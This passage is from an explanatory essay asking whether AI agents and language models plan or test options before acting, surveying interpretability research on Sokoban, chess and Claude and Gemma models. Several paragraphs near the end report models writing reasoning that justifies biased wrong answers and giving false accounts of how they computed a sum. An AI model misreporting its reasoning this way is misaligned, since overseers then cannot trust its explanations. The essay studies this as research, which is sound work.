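Search still improves play. In the same tournament, AlphaZero's rating was 1992 when it relied on its network's evaluations of positions and 2470 when it ran 400 simulations per move. By the standard rating formula, the version running simulations should take about 94 per cent of the points against the other. The same change raised the rating of another program, Leela Chess Zero, from 2418 to 2858.

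The DeepMind network compares options by scoring every legal move and playing the one with the highest score. Each score rates a move but doesn't describe how the opponent might reply. In this respect, the network resembles Dennett's queasy rat. It also evaluates each move separately, so the result for one move can't prompt it to reconsider another. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that scores positions instead of moves. A program applies the rules of chess to find the position after each legal move, then picks the move that leads to the position the network rates worst for the opponent. This version tests moves by simulation, but only one step ahead.

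A network that runs no explicit search may still do something similar internally. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes another chess network that finds a king walk from a famous game by Nigel Short, a manoeuvre that takes several moves to work. The network might have learned to recognise such opportunities, or it might work out part of the continuation internally. Bush and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Erik Jenner and others that found evidence of look-ahead inside a chess network. The most detailed evidence of this kind comes from a simpler game.

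### A Sokoban network trained without a model

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small grid until each is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used model-free learning to train a network on four-box puzzles. The network has a set of numbers for each square of the grid. In the version that later researchers studied most closely, it passes these numbers through three layers three times before choosing each move.

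Guez and colleagues took a "behaviourist" approach to planning. They looked for three things they would expect of a planner: success on new puzzles, learning from little data, and better play with more time. The network solved 99 per cent of ordinary test puzzles, compared with 84 per cent for an agent designed to simulate possible futures with a model. The researchers also made the network wait for up to ten steps before its first move, which gave it longer to process the same picture, and it solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty puzzles.

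It's hard to see why waiting would help an agent that had only a stored response to each picture. But the result doesn't show what the network was computing. A network might gradually refine its representation of the puzzle without computing the outcome of any particular sequence of moves.

Bush and colleagues therefore used probes on a network of the same design. Probes are simple classifiers trained to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and which way. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the picture of the puzzle, so they were reading information the network had computed.

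Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at a time. In one example, the network began with an obvious but blocked route and replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which box would go to which target. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate. The network began to benefit from extra time at about the point in training when the probes could read its plans reliably.

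To test whether the plans affected behaviour, the researchers intervened on the network's internal activity and checked whether the agent's behaviour changed as predicted. They made 200 puzzles in which the agent had a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 in which it had a short and a long route for pushing a box to its target. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and a pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with patterns from untrained probes.

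| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | With untrained probe | Box goes the long way | With untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the examples Bush and colleagues give, the network responded to the interventions by forming a new route that included squares they hadn't altered. This suggests that the interventions did more than close the short route, as a wall would. They are good evidence that the plan guides the agent, but weaker evidence that the network evaluates plans, because the researchers changed the plan itself and not a prediction about where it would lead. Their evidence of evaluation came mainly from watching particular plans change.

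### A plan, but perhaps no search

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguished a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search, which is a process that produces several plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. They found strong evidence of a plan, since their probe could predict over 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps in advance. But they concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They couldn't find a representation of how good each plan was, and extra time didn't help the network most on the puzzles where a standard search program has to examine the most positions.

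Their interventions used difficult puzzles instead of specially made ones. Changing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's next action as intended 49.3 per cent of the time. Many failures happened when the new direction would have trapped the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent. Changing the plan for the agent's movements had much less effect, probably because those movements mostly depend on where the boxes have to go. When the researchers imposed a poor plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better one. This resistance to bad plans is some evidence of evaluation, though a conflict between the altered square and the unaltered squares around it could also produce it.

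The same team noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a puzzle without touching a box. It receives a small penalty for each step, so training should have eliminated the habit unless it helped. The plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. Circling evidently gives the network time to complete its plan before it makes a push it can't undo.

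In a later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain how the network builds the plan, which they could read without probes. The network keeps several grids of numbers, each covering the whole puzzle. In some of these grids, which they call path channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction. Other path channels do the same for the agent.

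The network starts short stretches of path at the boxes and targets. On each pass, fixed connections extend a stretch by a few squares, usually straight ahead but sometimes round a corner. These connections encode how each move changes a position, so they form part of a world model, although nobody gave the network one. A wall produces negative numbers, which the same connections carry back along the stretch, erasing it and letting another route develop. If two routes would push a box in different directions from the same square, the stronger route suppresses the other.

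To test this explanation, the researchers stopped the 59 path channels from carrying information from one step to the next, and the network's success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. In a puzzle with two equally good routes, the network briefly represented both and then dropped one. When the researchers cut the connections through which the routes suppress each other, both remained active. The researchers also found similar channels and connections in four other networks trained separately.

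These findings weaken the earlier case against search. The network does represent competing routes, and it drops a route because of an obstacle further along. But it doesn't compare finished plans by their total length. It tends to choose the shorter of two routes because that route is the first to connect a box with a target. The researchers could make the agent take the longer one by adjusting the process.

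Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning an AI system that has learned to pursue a goal through its own internal reasoning. The term may be generous for a competition between paths, but before moving, the network does generate possible routes, check whether they are passable and drop the ones that aren't. This is offline hypothesis testing by the definition used here, though the range of hypotheses is narrow.

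The path channels are stimulus-decoupled in a clear sense, since they can represent a push from a square that the box won't reach for another 50 steps. They aren't response-decoupled, because each one's function is to produce movement in a certain direction. This needn't count against the network as a planner, since a plan is a directive representation and is supposed to lead to particular actions. The network's information about the effects of pushing is stored in its connections. It can use this information to extend any route in any puzzle but, as far as anyone has shown, for nothing else. Papineau describes most animals' causal knowledge in much the same way, but this network can use such information to reject a move it hasn't made.

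One limitation is that the network's layout matches the game, with a set of numbers for each square. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

### Does practice make an agent a tester?

Dreamer's training includes everything that hypothesis testing requires. The actor proposes actions, the world model predicts their outcomes, and those predictions make the actions more or less likely in future. This process closely resembles Dennett's inner environment.

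A fully trained DreamerV3 would play exactly as before if an engineer removed its critic, its reward predictor and the part of its world model that predicts the next situation without seeing it, because it uses none of these parts to choose an action. Without the corresponding parts, MuZero could no longer search and would have to play its first guess.

One could reply that people also test their options in advance. The night before a climb, a climber might imagine two ways past an overhang, reject one and choose the other. The next day they climb it without deliberating. They clearly tried out their options before acting, even if hours before.

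But the climber tested a move for that overhang. Dreamer's imagined sequences start from situations in its recorded experience, and each slightly changes a policy that the agent uses in every situation. In a newly generated Minecraft world, the agent can come to a cliff it has never imagined climbing. The climber also remembers the rejected route and perhaps why they rejected it, so they can reconsider if they hear in the morning that a hold has broken off. Dreamer's actor keeps no record of the alternatives. If someone corrected its world model, the actor would keep choosing the same moves until it had been trained in the corrected model, like the agent with the stored table at the blocked door.

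The chess network's skill also comes from a huge number of simulated continuations, but Stockfish ran them. Few people would say that the network tested its moves because Stockfish had once tested similar ones. Anyone who says the trained Dreamer tests its moves would have to explain why it matters that the earlier simulations took place in the same system. Guez and colleagues asked in 2019 whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. It should if the question is whether the network tried out its options.

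When an agent is trained in simulation, the learning system tests hypotheses about which policy to have, not which move to make now, and the trained agent is the product of that testing. DreamerV3 alternates between playing and imagining while it learns, so the two processes are at least interwoven. Dreamer 4 finishes all its imagining before its first real move. The Sokoban network had no model to practise in, yet it tries out routes when it plays. You therefore can't reliably tell what an agent does before it acts from its training method or from the label "model-free".

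An agent can gain most of the benefit of simulation without simulating when it acts. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, studied what planning contributes to MuZero. They found it most useful during learning, where it improves the policy and provides better data. Simple, shallow searches did as well as complex ones except on the hardest reasoning tasks, and planning alone wasn't enough to make an agent generalise well.

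The table applies the criteria to each system as it acts after training.

| System | Response-decoupled? | Stimulus-decoupled? | Camp's criterion, as restated | Success at its task | Tries out options before a move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Partly: many moves, one goal | Yes | Partly: earlier results guide the search, but the goal is fixed | Superhuman at chess, shogi and Go | Yes |
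| DreamerV3 | Probably | Possibly, through memory | Little evidence | First diamonds without human examples | No |
| Dreamer 4 | Probably: one model serves 20 tasks | Possibly, through memory | Partly: the task affects the action | Diamonds in 0.7% of games | No |
| Chess network without search | No evidence | No evidence | No | Grandmaster level in fast games | Scores each move without simulating it |
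| Sokoban network | Not in its path channels | Yes | Partly: the plan changes while the picture stays the same | 99% of ordinary puzzles | Yes, within narrow limits |

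## Language models: plans, held concepts and written reasoning

The Sokoban network keeps its plans in grids that match the puzzle, so researchers knew roughly where to look for them. A language model works on text about almost anything. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the network passes long lists of numbers through dozens of layers, which combine them with results from earlier in the text. The last layer gives every possible next token a probability. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

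### One feature, many tasks

Language models do well if the test is response-decoupling. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic. They trained a second, more readable network to stand in for parts of Haiku. It represents Haiku's internal activity with 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognisable concept. They traced how these features affected one another on a particular prompt, used this to form a hypothesis about how Haiku reached its answer, and tested the hypothesis by intervening on Haiku itself. The tracing gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they report the successes, so their findings show what can happen inside the model but not how often it does.

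One feature helps Haiku add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. It is also active when Haiku continues a table of astronomical measurements, in which a period that began at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. The same feature helps Haiku date a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared 36 years after 1959. Replacing this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

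Some features are more closely tied to a default response, though context can change how the model uses them. The features for 4 + 5 push Haiku towards writing "9" unless the context shows that there is more to work out. In (4 + 5) × 3, they contribute to a calculation that ends in 27.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic study, provides a more direct test, mainly using a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues used a method they call the Jacobian lens to find, for each word in the model's vocabulary, the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later, on average over a thousand prompts. Applied to the activity at one point in a text, the lens gives a short list of words that the model is disposed to produce, even if it never produces them.

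The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, highlight one experiment in this study. While Claude was processing a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced its pattern for Spanish with its pattern for French. When they asked what language the passage was in, Claude answered French. It gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and the franc as the currency before the euro. But when it had to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

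So the model used a single representation of the language for at least three tasks, and changing that representation changed the answer to each. This is much better evidence than Papineau could get from watching an animal use a tree in two ways, because it rules out a separate link from the passage to each answer. The model evidently relied on something else to continue the passage. It therefore has some states that serve one purpose, like the frog's, and others that serve many.

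If the three tasks counted as one because they all serve the goal the model was trained for, producing the right next token, then no animal would have response-decoupled states either, since natural selection shaped all animals for survival and reproduction. A better objection is that the Jacobian lens finds states by their tendency to make the model produce a word, so perhaps the state for France just has the function of getting "France" written.

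Another experiment that Dehaene and Naccache describe counts against this. The researchers gave Claude a passage that implied France without naming it, by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. They then removed the pattern for France from some of the earlier layers in which the lens finds meaningful content. Claude could still name France almost as well as before, but when asked for a different country, it named France about five times as often, so the representation in those layers was helping it avoid the word.

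### What counts as absent for a language model?

Stimulus-decoupling is harder to judge. For a model that processes only text, we can treat the text as its surroundings and test whether it can represent something that the text hasn't mentioned and that isn't about to come next. Testing whether it can represent a rabbit when no rabbit is present is less informative, because such a model never encounters one. Every representation it has of the outside world would pass, including one that became active only when the word "rabbit" appeared.

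Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes ahead when it writes verse. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, so it had not waited until the last word to look for a rhyme. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them.

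The "rabbit" features also affected the words before the rhyme by promoting features for comparisons, which promoted the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the earlier words to fit. When they inserted a feature for "green", Haiku wrote a line ending in "green". These interventions worked only at the line break, which suggests that Haiku had selected a target word there.

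The researchers then inserted "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about moonlight, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which prepares for the new ending. In a verse about a bot named Claude, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", where the earlier words hardly lead up to "green". When the researchers did not intervene, they found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the method may have missed the features, or Haiku may not have planned.

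The plan for "rabbit" is a directive representation, like the Sokoban network's planned routes, but its parts have more uses. The "green" feature, for example, is also active when the word "green" appears in ordinary text, even if it is misspelt. Haiku therefore seems to use the same state to detect a word and to plan to write it.

Haiku also had two candidates active at once, which looks like the beginning of a comparison. However, the study doesn't show that Haiku worked out a line for each and dropped one because its line was worse. "Rabbit" may simply have had more support, since the first line mentions a carrot.

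### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Anthropic doesn't release Haiku's internal workings, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment on it. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) made this criticism and applied a simpler method to 23 open models of various sizes. They averaged a model's activity at the end of many lines that rhyme with "pain", did the same for lines that rhyme with "sick", and took the difference. Adding this difference to the model's activity at a single point in a new poem should steer the model from one rhyme to the other.

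It did so in nearly every model, about as reliably as the model rhymed without steering. To find out whether the earlier words changed too, the researchers removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. In a couplet about a bird's wing, for example, one model originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards another rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where the earlier words make "light" very easy to predict. All 23 models supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance when completing unsteered lines, and they generally supplied the new rhyme about as often when completing steered ones.

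Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used a method closer to Anthropic's and reached a less favourable conclusion about the Qwen-3 family. They argue that a representation of a future word shows planning only if it causes the model to produce that word and to write something beforehand that prepares for it. Being able to read the word from the model's activity isn't enough, because a model that always wrote the same word would pass that test.

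A very short plan can meet both conditions. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a". The model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) usually chose "an" when the next word required it. It did worse when the researchers suppressed its features for "accountant". Some medium-sized models had similar features but used them less successfully, and they often chose the right article when the researchers strengthened those features.

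The results for couplets were different. The largest Qwen-3 model that Hanna and Ameisen studied in this way rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. When they steered it to a new rhyme, it produced that rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but the words before the new rhyme didn't make it any easier to reach. The model seemed to write most of the second line with little preparation, detect that the line was nearly over, and then use the end of the first line to find a matching sound.

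The two studies' results may differ partly because they tested the earlier words differently. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the second line could point to a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering during the test, which could have hidden a small contribution from the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen also saw signs of improvement in the larger models.

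It also matters where the steering is applied. In most of the models Maar and colleagues tested, steering worked well on the last word of the first line but not at the line break. Changing how a model represents the word it has just processed is rather like giving it a different first line, so a model that only looked back for a sound when it needed one would switch rhymes too. Successful steering at the line break, where there is no rhyming word, is better evidence of a plan, but only two sizes of Google's Gemma models showed it. Ma and Rui found much the same in *Where's the Plan?*. They could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in three families of models, but only the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 depended on that activity.

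All these models can write a passable couplet, so a reader can't tell from the verse which ones picked the rhyme at the line break and which found it a word or two before the end. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning might come late because, in basic training, models learn to predict each word of an existing text and receive the correct earlier words whatever they predicted. A model that fails to prepare for "accountant" is still given "an" before it. Reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

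### Thinking of one thing while writing another

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) tested whether a model can represent something that, unlike a planned rhyme, doesn't belong in the text it is writing. Lindsey told nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while copying out a sentence.

To measure the result, Lindsey first computed a pattern of activity for each word. The pattern for aquariums, for example, was the model's activity when someone asked it about aquariums, minus its average activity for other words. Lindsey then used cosine similarity to measure how closely the model's activity matched the pattern while it wrote the unrelated sentence. Cosine similarity is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

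All nine models represented the word more strongly than unrelated words when Lindsey told them to think about it. They represented it less strongly when he told them not to, though most still represented it to some extent. Promising them a reward for thinking about the word had nearly the same effect as telling them to.

"Think about aquariums" and "don't think about aquariums" differ in wording as well as in what they ask for, so perhaps any positive remark about aquariums produces more activity than a negative one. To test this, Lindsey tried remarks that asked for nothing, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The difference in activity between these was much smaller, or absent. The models were responding to what the instruction required, and not just to a "don't".

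In the oldest models, the pattern was still present in the last layer, as if they were about to write the word. In Opus 4.1, it had faded by the last layer, so it had almost no effect on the text. The pattern in Opus 4.1 is a clear case of a representation that is active without producing its usual response.

Lindsey's own explanation is modest and relies on attention heads, the transformer components that carry information from earlier in a text to later positions. Some heads probably carry every recent word forward a little. An instruction to think about a word may mark that word for more of their attention, through a mechanism that developed for requests to write about a topic. If so, the model retains a word that the prompt supplied, and Gärdenfors would call that representation cued because the prompt triggered it.

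Two studies from 2026 repeated the experiment in different forms. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which can process images. The model was shown a picture and produced the same sentence about it each time, under instructions either to imagine some other object or not to think about that object. In the later layers, the "imagine" instruction produced a stronger representation of the object for at least 95 per cent of 150 concepts. Neither instruction consistently produced a stronger representation of an unrelated concept. So the effect isn't limited to Claude, and differences in the model's wording can't explain it.

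In Gurnee and colleagues' tests of Claude, merely mentioning a concept could prime it almost as strongly as an instruction to concentrate on it. That supports the modest explanation for single words. But they also told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. Neither number was in the prompt or the sentence, so the model had to work them out. Attention heads that only carried words forward could not have supplied them.

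Holding something in mind is useful for planning only if a creature can keep it apart from what it perceives, as the toolmaking chimpanzee must with its imagined twig. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested whether Gemma can do this by inserting a concept into its activity, then asking what it saw and whether anyone had inserted a thought. In 35 per cent of trials with a blank grey image, Gemma named the concept as a thought and not as something it saw. This fell to 3 per cent when the image showed another object. When the researchers inserted the concept more strongly, Gemma often reported it as something in the picture. When they inserted a visual pattern while Gemma was processing photographs, 87 per cent of its captions mentioned an object that wasn't there.

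An inserted concept may not behave like one the model has called up itself, so these failures don't prove that Gemma would confuse its own plans with its surroundings. But they do suggest caution about trusting what models say they have in mind. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models can detect that something unusual has happened inside them even when they can't reliably identify the concept. In those cases, they tend to name a common, concrete one.

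### Does a prompt control a model?

In every experiment so far, the model was responding to a prompt. Dehaene and Naccache describe transformers as working only in a "reactive mode", because activity passes through the layers from first to last and then stops, whereas a brain stays active by itself. But they note that successive layers can perform successive steps, as seems to happen in silent arithmetic, and that a model's output becomes part of its next input, so it can continue for as long as someone lets it run.

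Camp's passive reactors depend on the stimulus for both what they think and when they think it. Agents built on language models now often work for hours on one instruction. Suppose someone tells an agent to find out why a company's nightly backup keeps failing. Three hours later it is comparing two versions of a settings file that the instruction never mentioned, because it has already ruled out a full disk and an expired password. It is working on backups because of the instruction, but its own earlier findings led it to this file.

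A sceptic could say that the latest stimulus still controls each step: the agent ran a command, the result contained a file name, and that name prompted the next command. Hours of activity don't rule this out, since the wasp at her burrow also kept going for forty trips. To answer the sceptic, someone would have to show that the same result would have led to a different command if the agent's task or earlier findings had been different.

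Gurnee and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They gave Claude the same passage after two different questions. One asked it to predict the next word, which had to be an adjective, and the other asked what part of speech that word would be. Claude answered both correctly, but the Jacobian lens showed the word "adjective" during the passage only after the second question. Since the passage was the same, the task must have made the difference. However, both are familiar kinds of question, and training might have linked each to its own way of processing a text.

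Language models do worse when only something irrelevant to the task changes. Claude represents a concept more when told to ignore it than when the concept isn't mentioned, although people have the same trouble when they try not to think of a white bear. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked Gemma about an inserted thought before asking about the picture, its ability to name the thought fell from 35 per cent to zero. An agent this sensitive to wording is partly controlled by its input, even if its task also guides it.

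An agent can think about a task that someone else gave it, just as an employee who works only on what the manager assigns is still thinking about the work. A further objection is that Camp counts hunger as a stimulus, so an instruction could be like a hunger that someone else switches on. But hunger confines an animal to thoughts about food, while instructions can set a model thinking about backups, rhymes or the currency of Spain. The agent in the example lacks independence in choosing its goals, but this doesn't mean that the prompt decides each of its thoughts.

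### Written reasoning as simulation

Many agents write between actions. Developers train models to set out their reasoning in words before they answer or act, and the model processes those words as it continues. An agent that is about to delete an old database table might write that the orders page still uses the table, that deleting it would break the page, and that it should move the data first. If the agent holds off because of those sentences, it has run an offline simulation in writing.

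Clark's example of the sketched barn door supports calling this thought, since marks on paper helped someone decide what to build. The sentence about the orders page can likewise help the agent decide what to do. It also has no fixed use, since the agent could put it in a report or use it to warn a colleague.

Writing may also let the network do reasoning that it otherwise couldn't. Maar and colleagues cite an argument by Subbarao Kambhampati and others that a system that spends the same time on every token can't do principled reasoning by itself. Whether or not that holds in general, a single pass through the layers allows only a limited number of sequential steps. If the model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can start from it.

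On the opposite view, each written word is a piece of behaviour that cues the next. Facchin's wasps mark the places they have searched and later avoid the marks, but they needn't be thinking by means of them. Similarly, a model that has learned which sentences usually follow which could produce a convincing page of reasoning without thinking by means of what it writes.

This comparison leaves out that at least some models can also draw on their earlier internal activity. In another experiment, Lindsey forced Claude to give an irrelevant one-word answer, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey had inserted the pattern for bread into its activity before that answer, Claude was more likely to accept the word as its own. Inserting the pattern afterwards didn't have this effect. The text was the same in each case, so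 something outside the text affected what Claude wrote later. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Gemma, using pictures, and found almost none.

Responding to what one has written doesn't rule out thinking. Someone doing long division on paper responds to each figure they have written. The figures are part of the reasoning because, under the rules of division, a different figure would lead to a different answer. So what matters is whether what a model writes determines what it concludes.

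### Does the text drive the answer?

Sometimes a model's answer shapes the reasoning written before it. Maar and colleagues cite Miles Turpin and others (2023), who biased models towards wrong answers and found that the models frequently wrote reasoning to justify those answers. A 2025 study by Yanda Chen and others extended the finding to newer models that specialise in reasoning. Maar and colleagues regard this as the same kind of planning as in verse, with the wrong answer in place of the rhyme word "rabbit" and the reasoning in place of the line that leads up to it. In the same way, an agent might write a careful case against deleting a table when something else had already determined that it wouldn't delete it.

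A model's account of its own reasoning can also be wrong when nobody has biased it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. One set of features had estimated that the sum was near 92, while another had computed the last digit, 5. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, Haiku described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The example shows that a model can fluently describe a standard method without having used it. It doesn't show that reasoning written before an answer has no effect, because Haiku wrote its explanation afterwards.

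Even accurate written reasoning can be unnecessary for reaching an answer. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answered Austin. It had represented Texas internally before answering, without writing it. When the researchers replaced its features for Texas with those for California, it answered Sacramento. If Haiku had first written that Dallas is in Texas, the sentence would have described a real step in its reasoning, but Haiku could have taken that step without writing it.

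Finding that a model solves a problem only when it writes first also doesn't show that it uses what it wrote. Writing gives the network more passes before it has to answer, and the Sokoban network benefited from extra time without writing anything. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by changing one figure partway through a written calculation and letting the model continue. If the final answer changes as the new figure requires, the model was relying on the text for the result. If the model gives the original answer, it must have had the result from somewhere else. If it corrects the figure, it has compared the text with something it computed independently, and the text is only part of the process.

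The outcome will probably vary between problems, even within a single model. It likely depends on how much the network can work out in one pass, which is changing as recent models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. An agent that deletes nothing and writes no reasoning may therefore have rejected the deletion internally, just as Claude got from nine to seven while copying a sentence about a painting. To find out, researchers would have to change the agent's predictions about the orders page, wherever they are stored, and see whether it then deleted the table.

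## From decoupled representation to testing hypotheses offline

Decoupling isn't sufficient for offline hypothesis testing. Someone waiting for a train might remember a walk along a river last summer. The memory is stimulus-decoupled because the river is miles away, and response-decoupled because it doesn't serve to prompt any particular action. But the person isn't trying to find anything out, and nothing in the memory leads them to accept or reject an idea. A daydream about winning the lottery doesn't test a hypothesis either, even though it concerns an event that has never happened.

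An ordinary belief can also be decoupled in both ways without being a hypothesis, which is an idea the thinker hasn't accepted yet. For example, someone who believes there is an umbrella in the hall closet has already accepted that idea and will go to the closet when it rains.

Stimulus-decoupling does seem necessary. Testing an action offline means working out results that haven't happened, so the states that represent those results have to be active while the results are absent. Response-decoupling is necessary only for some kinds of testing. Testing a candidate action doesn't require it, as the Sokoban network's path channels showed. Testing a claim does, because a state that could feed into only one action would be little use for checking the claim against different kinds of evidence. For example, someone lying in bed can check the claim that the lower road floods after rain against the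 mud they once saw on a wall there, a neighbour's complaints or the slope of the valley.

The traveller in the dark hotel room shows what else testing needs. They considered the lower road without setting out on it, worked out that it would be under water, judged that this ruled it out, and took the other road. That suggests four requirements:

1. The agent holds a candidate, which may be an action or a claim, without believing it or acting on it.
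2. It derives consequences of the candidate from a model.
3. It assesses those consequences against an aim or against what it knows.
4. The assessment affects what it goes on to do or believe.

### Supposing without believing

Children begin to pretend at around 18 to 24 months, while they are still learning what ordinary things are. Leslie (1987), in *Pretense and Representation*, asked why pretending doesn't disrupt this learning. Suppose a child pretends that a banana is a telephone by applying their concept of a telephone to the banana. The concept would then cover bananas as well as telephones, and each new game would blur it further. Eventually the child couldn't pretend that a banana was a telephone, because for them it really would be one. Leslie called this problem representational abuse.

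In Leslie's solution, the child copies the ordinary representation, "this is a banana", and puts the copy inside something like quotation marks. The child can change the copy to "this banana is a telephone" without changing what they know, because the original stays outside the marks and works as before. Leslie called this step decoupling, but Sterelny uses the term differently. A representation inside the marks no longer counts as a statement about the world, whereas the umbrella belief still does.

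The child can still reason inside the marks. In a later experiment by Leslie, children pretended to fill two toy cups with tea or juice. The experimenter turned one cup upside down, shook it, put it back and asked which cup was empty. Two-year-olds pointed to the one that had been turned over, although both cups had always been empty. On Leslie's account, they used their ordinary knowledge that liquid pours out of an upturned cup. If a premise is inside the marks, the conclusion drawn from it stays there too, so a child can conclude that the pretend tea has made the table wet without believing that the table is wet.

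In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, the philosophers Nichols and Stich proposed a separate store instead of marks. This store, the Possible World Box, holds representations of what the world would be like if some assumption were true. The "box" is a way of grouping states that have similar causes and effects, and needn't be one place in the brain. Nichols and Stich suspect that people also use it to reason about hypothetical situations and to plan what to do if something happens.

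In Nichols and Stich's theory, a supposition goes into the store along with everything the person believes, except the beliefs that conflict with it. The person then draws inferences from the store's contents in the usual way. When Nichols and Stich asked students to act out a visit to a fast-food restaurant, one "cashier" charged $4.85, took a twenty in play money and used ordinary arithmetic to give $15.15 change.

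The hard part is deciding which beliefs conflict with the supposition. A traveller who supposes that engineers have raised the lower road must set aside the belief that the road will flood, but keep the beliefs that it rained all night and that the river is rising. Nichols and Stich attribute this sorting to the mechanism that revises people's beliefs when they learn something new, and admit that nobody knows how it works.

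Leslie's theory also includes the stronger claim that children can pretend, and can recognise pretence in others, only because they have an innate concept of pretending (Friedman and Leslie, 2007). That claim has long been debated, but the first requirement doesn't depend on it. An agent has to keep its suppositions apart from its beliefs, and it could do so without having the concept of a supposition.

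Engineers can build this separation into an agent. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes an agent that decides, before it runs an experiment, which results would support a hypothesis and which would count against it. If the result is unclear, the agent keeps the hypothesis pending, neither confirmed nor refuted. Without such a design, a network may confuse the two, as Gemma did when it reported inserted concepts as things in the picture.

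Pretence can meet the first two requirements without meeting any others. Two of the students pretended to be a waiter and a diner in an expensive restaurant. When the diner asked for a sharper knife, the waiter brought a two-handed Japanese sword, used it to chop peppercorns, and accidentally beheaded the diner's companion. The premise didn't imply any of this, so Nichols and Stich add a further mechanism that embellishes a story without inferring anything. Embellishment can give a tester new candidates. But if the storyteller can choose what happens next, a bad ending isn't evidence that the first step was a mistake.

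### The rat that avoids a food after one illness

Dennett's queasy rat has the opposite shortcoming, since it judges without working anything out. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck had questioned how small changes to existing abilities could turn creatures that learn by trial into creatures that test their options internally. Dennett admitted that he had neglected this question, and suggested that there may be creatures in between, which rank their options by the feeling that each one immediately arouses. He considers the rat an extreme case of such a creature.

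The rat's reaction works like an assessment of the food and affects what the rat does, even when the food didn't cause the illness. In the 1950s the psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats sweetened water while exposing them to radiation that made them ill. The rats later avoided sweetened water, though it had done them no harm. People can acquire aversions in the same way, but a person who learns about the radiation can conclude that the water is safe, even if it still disgusts them.

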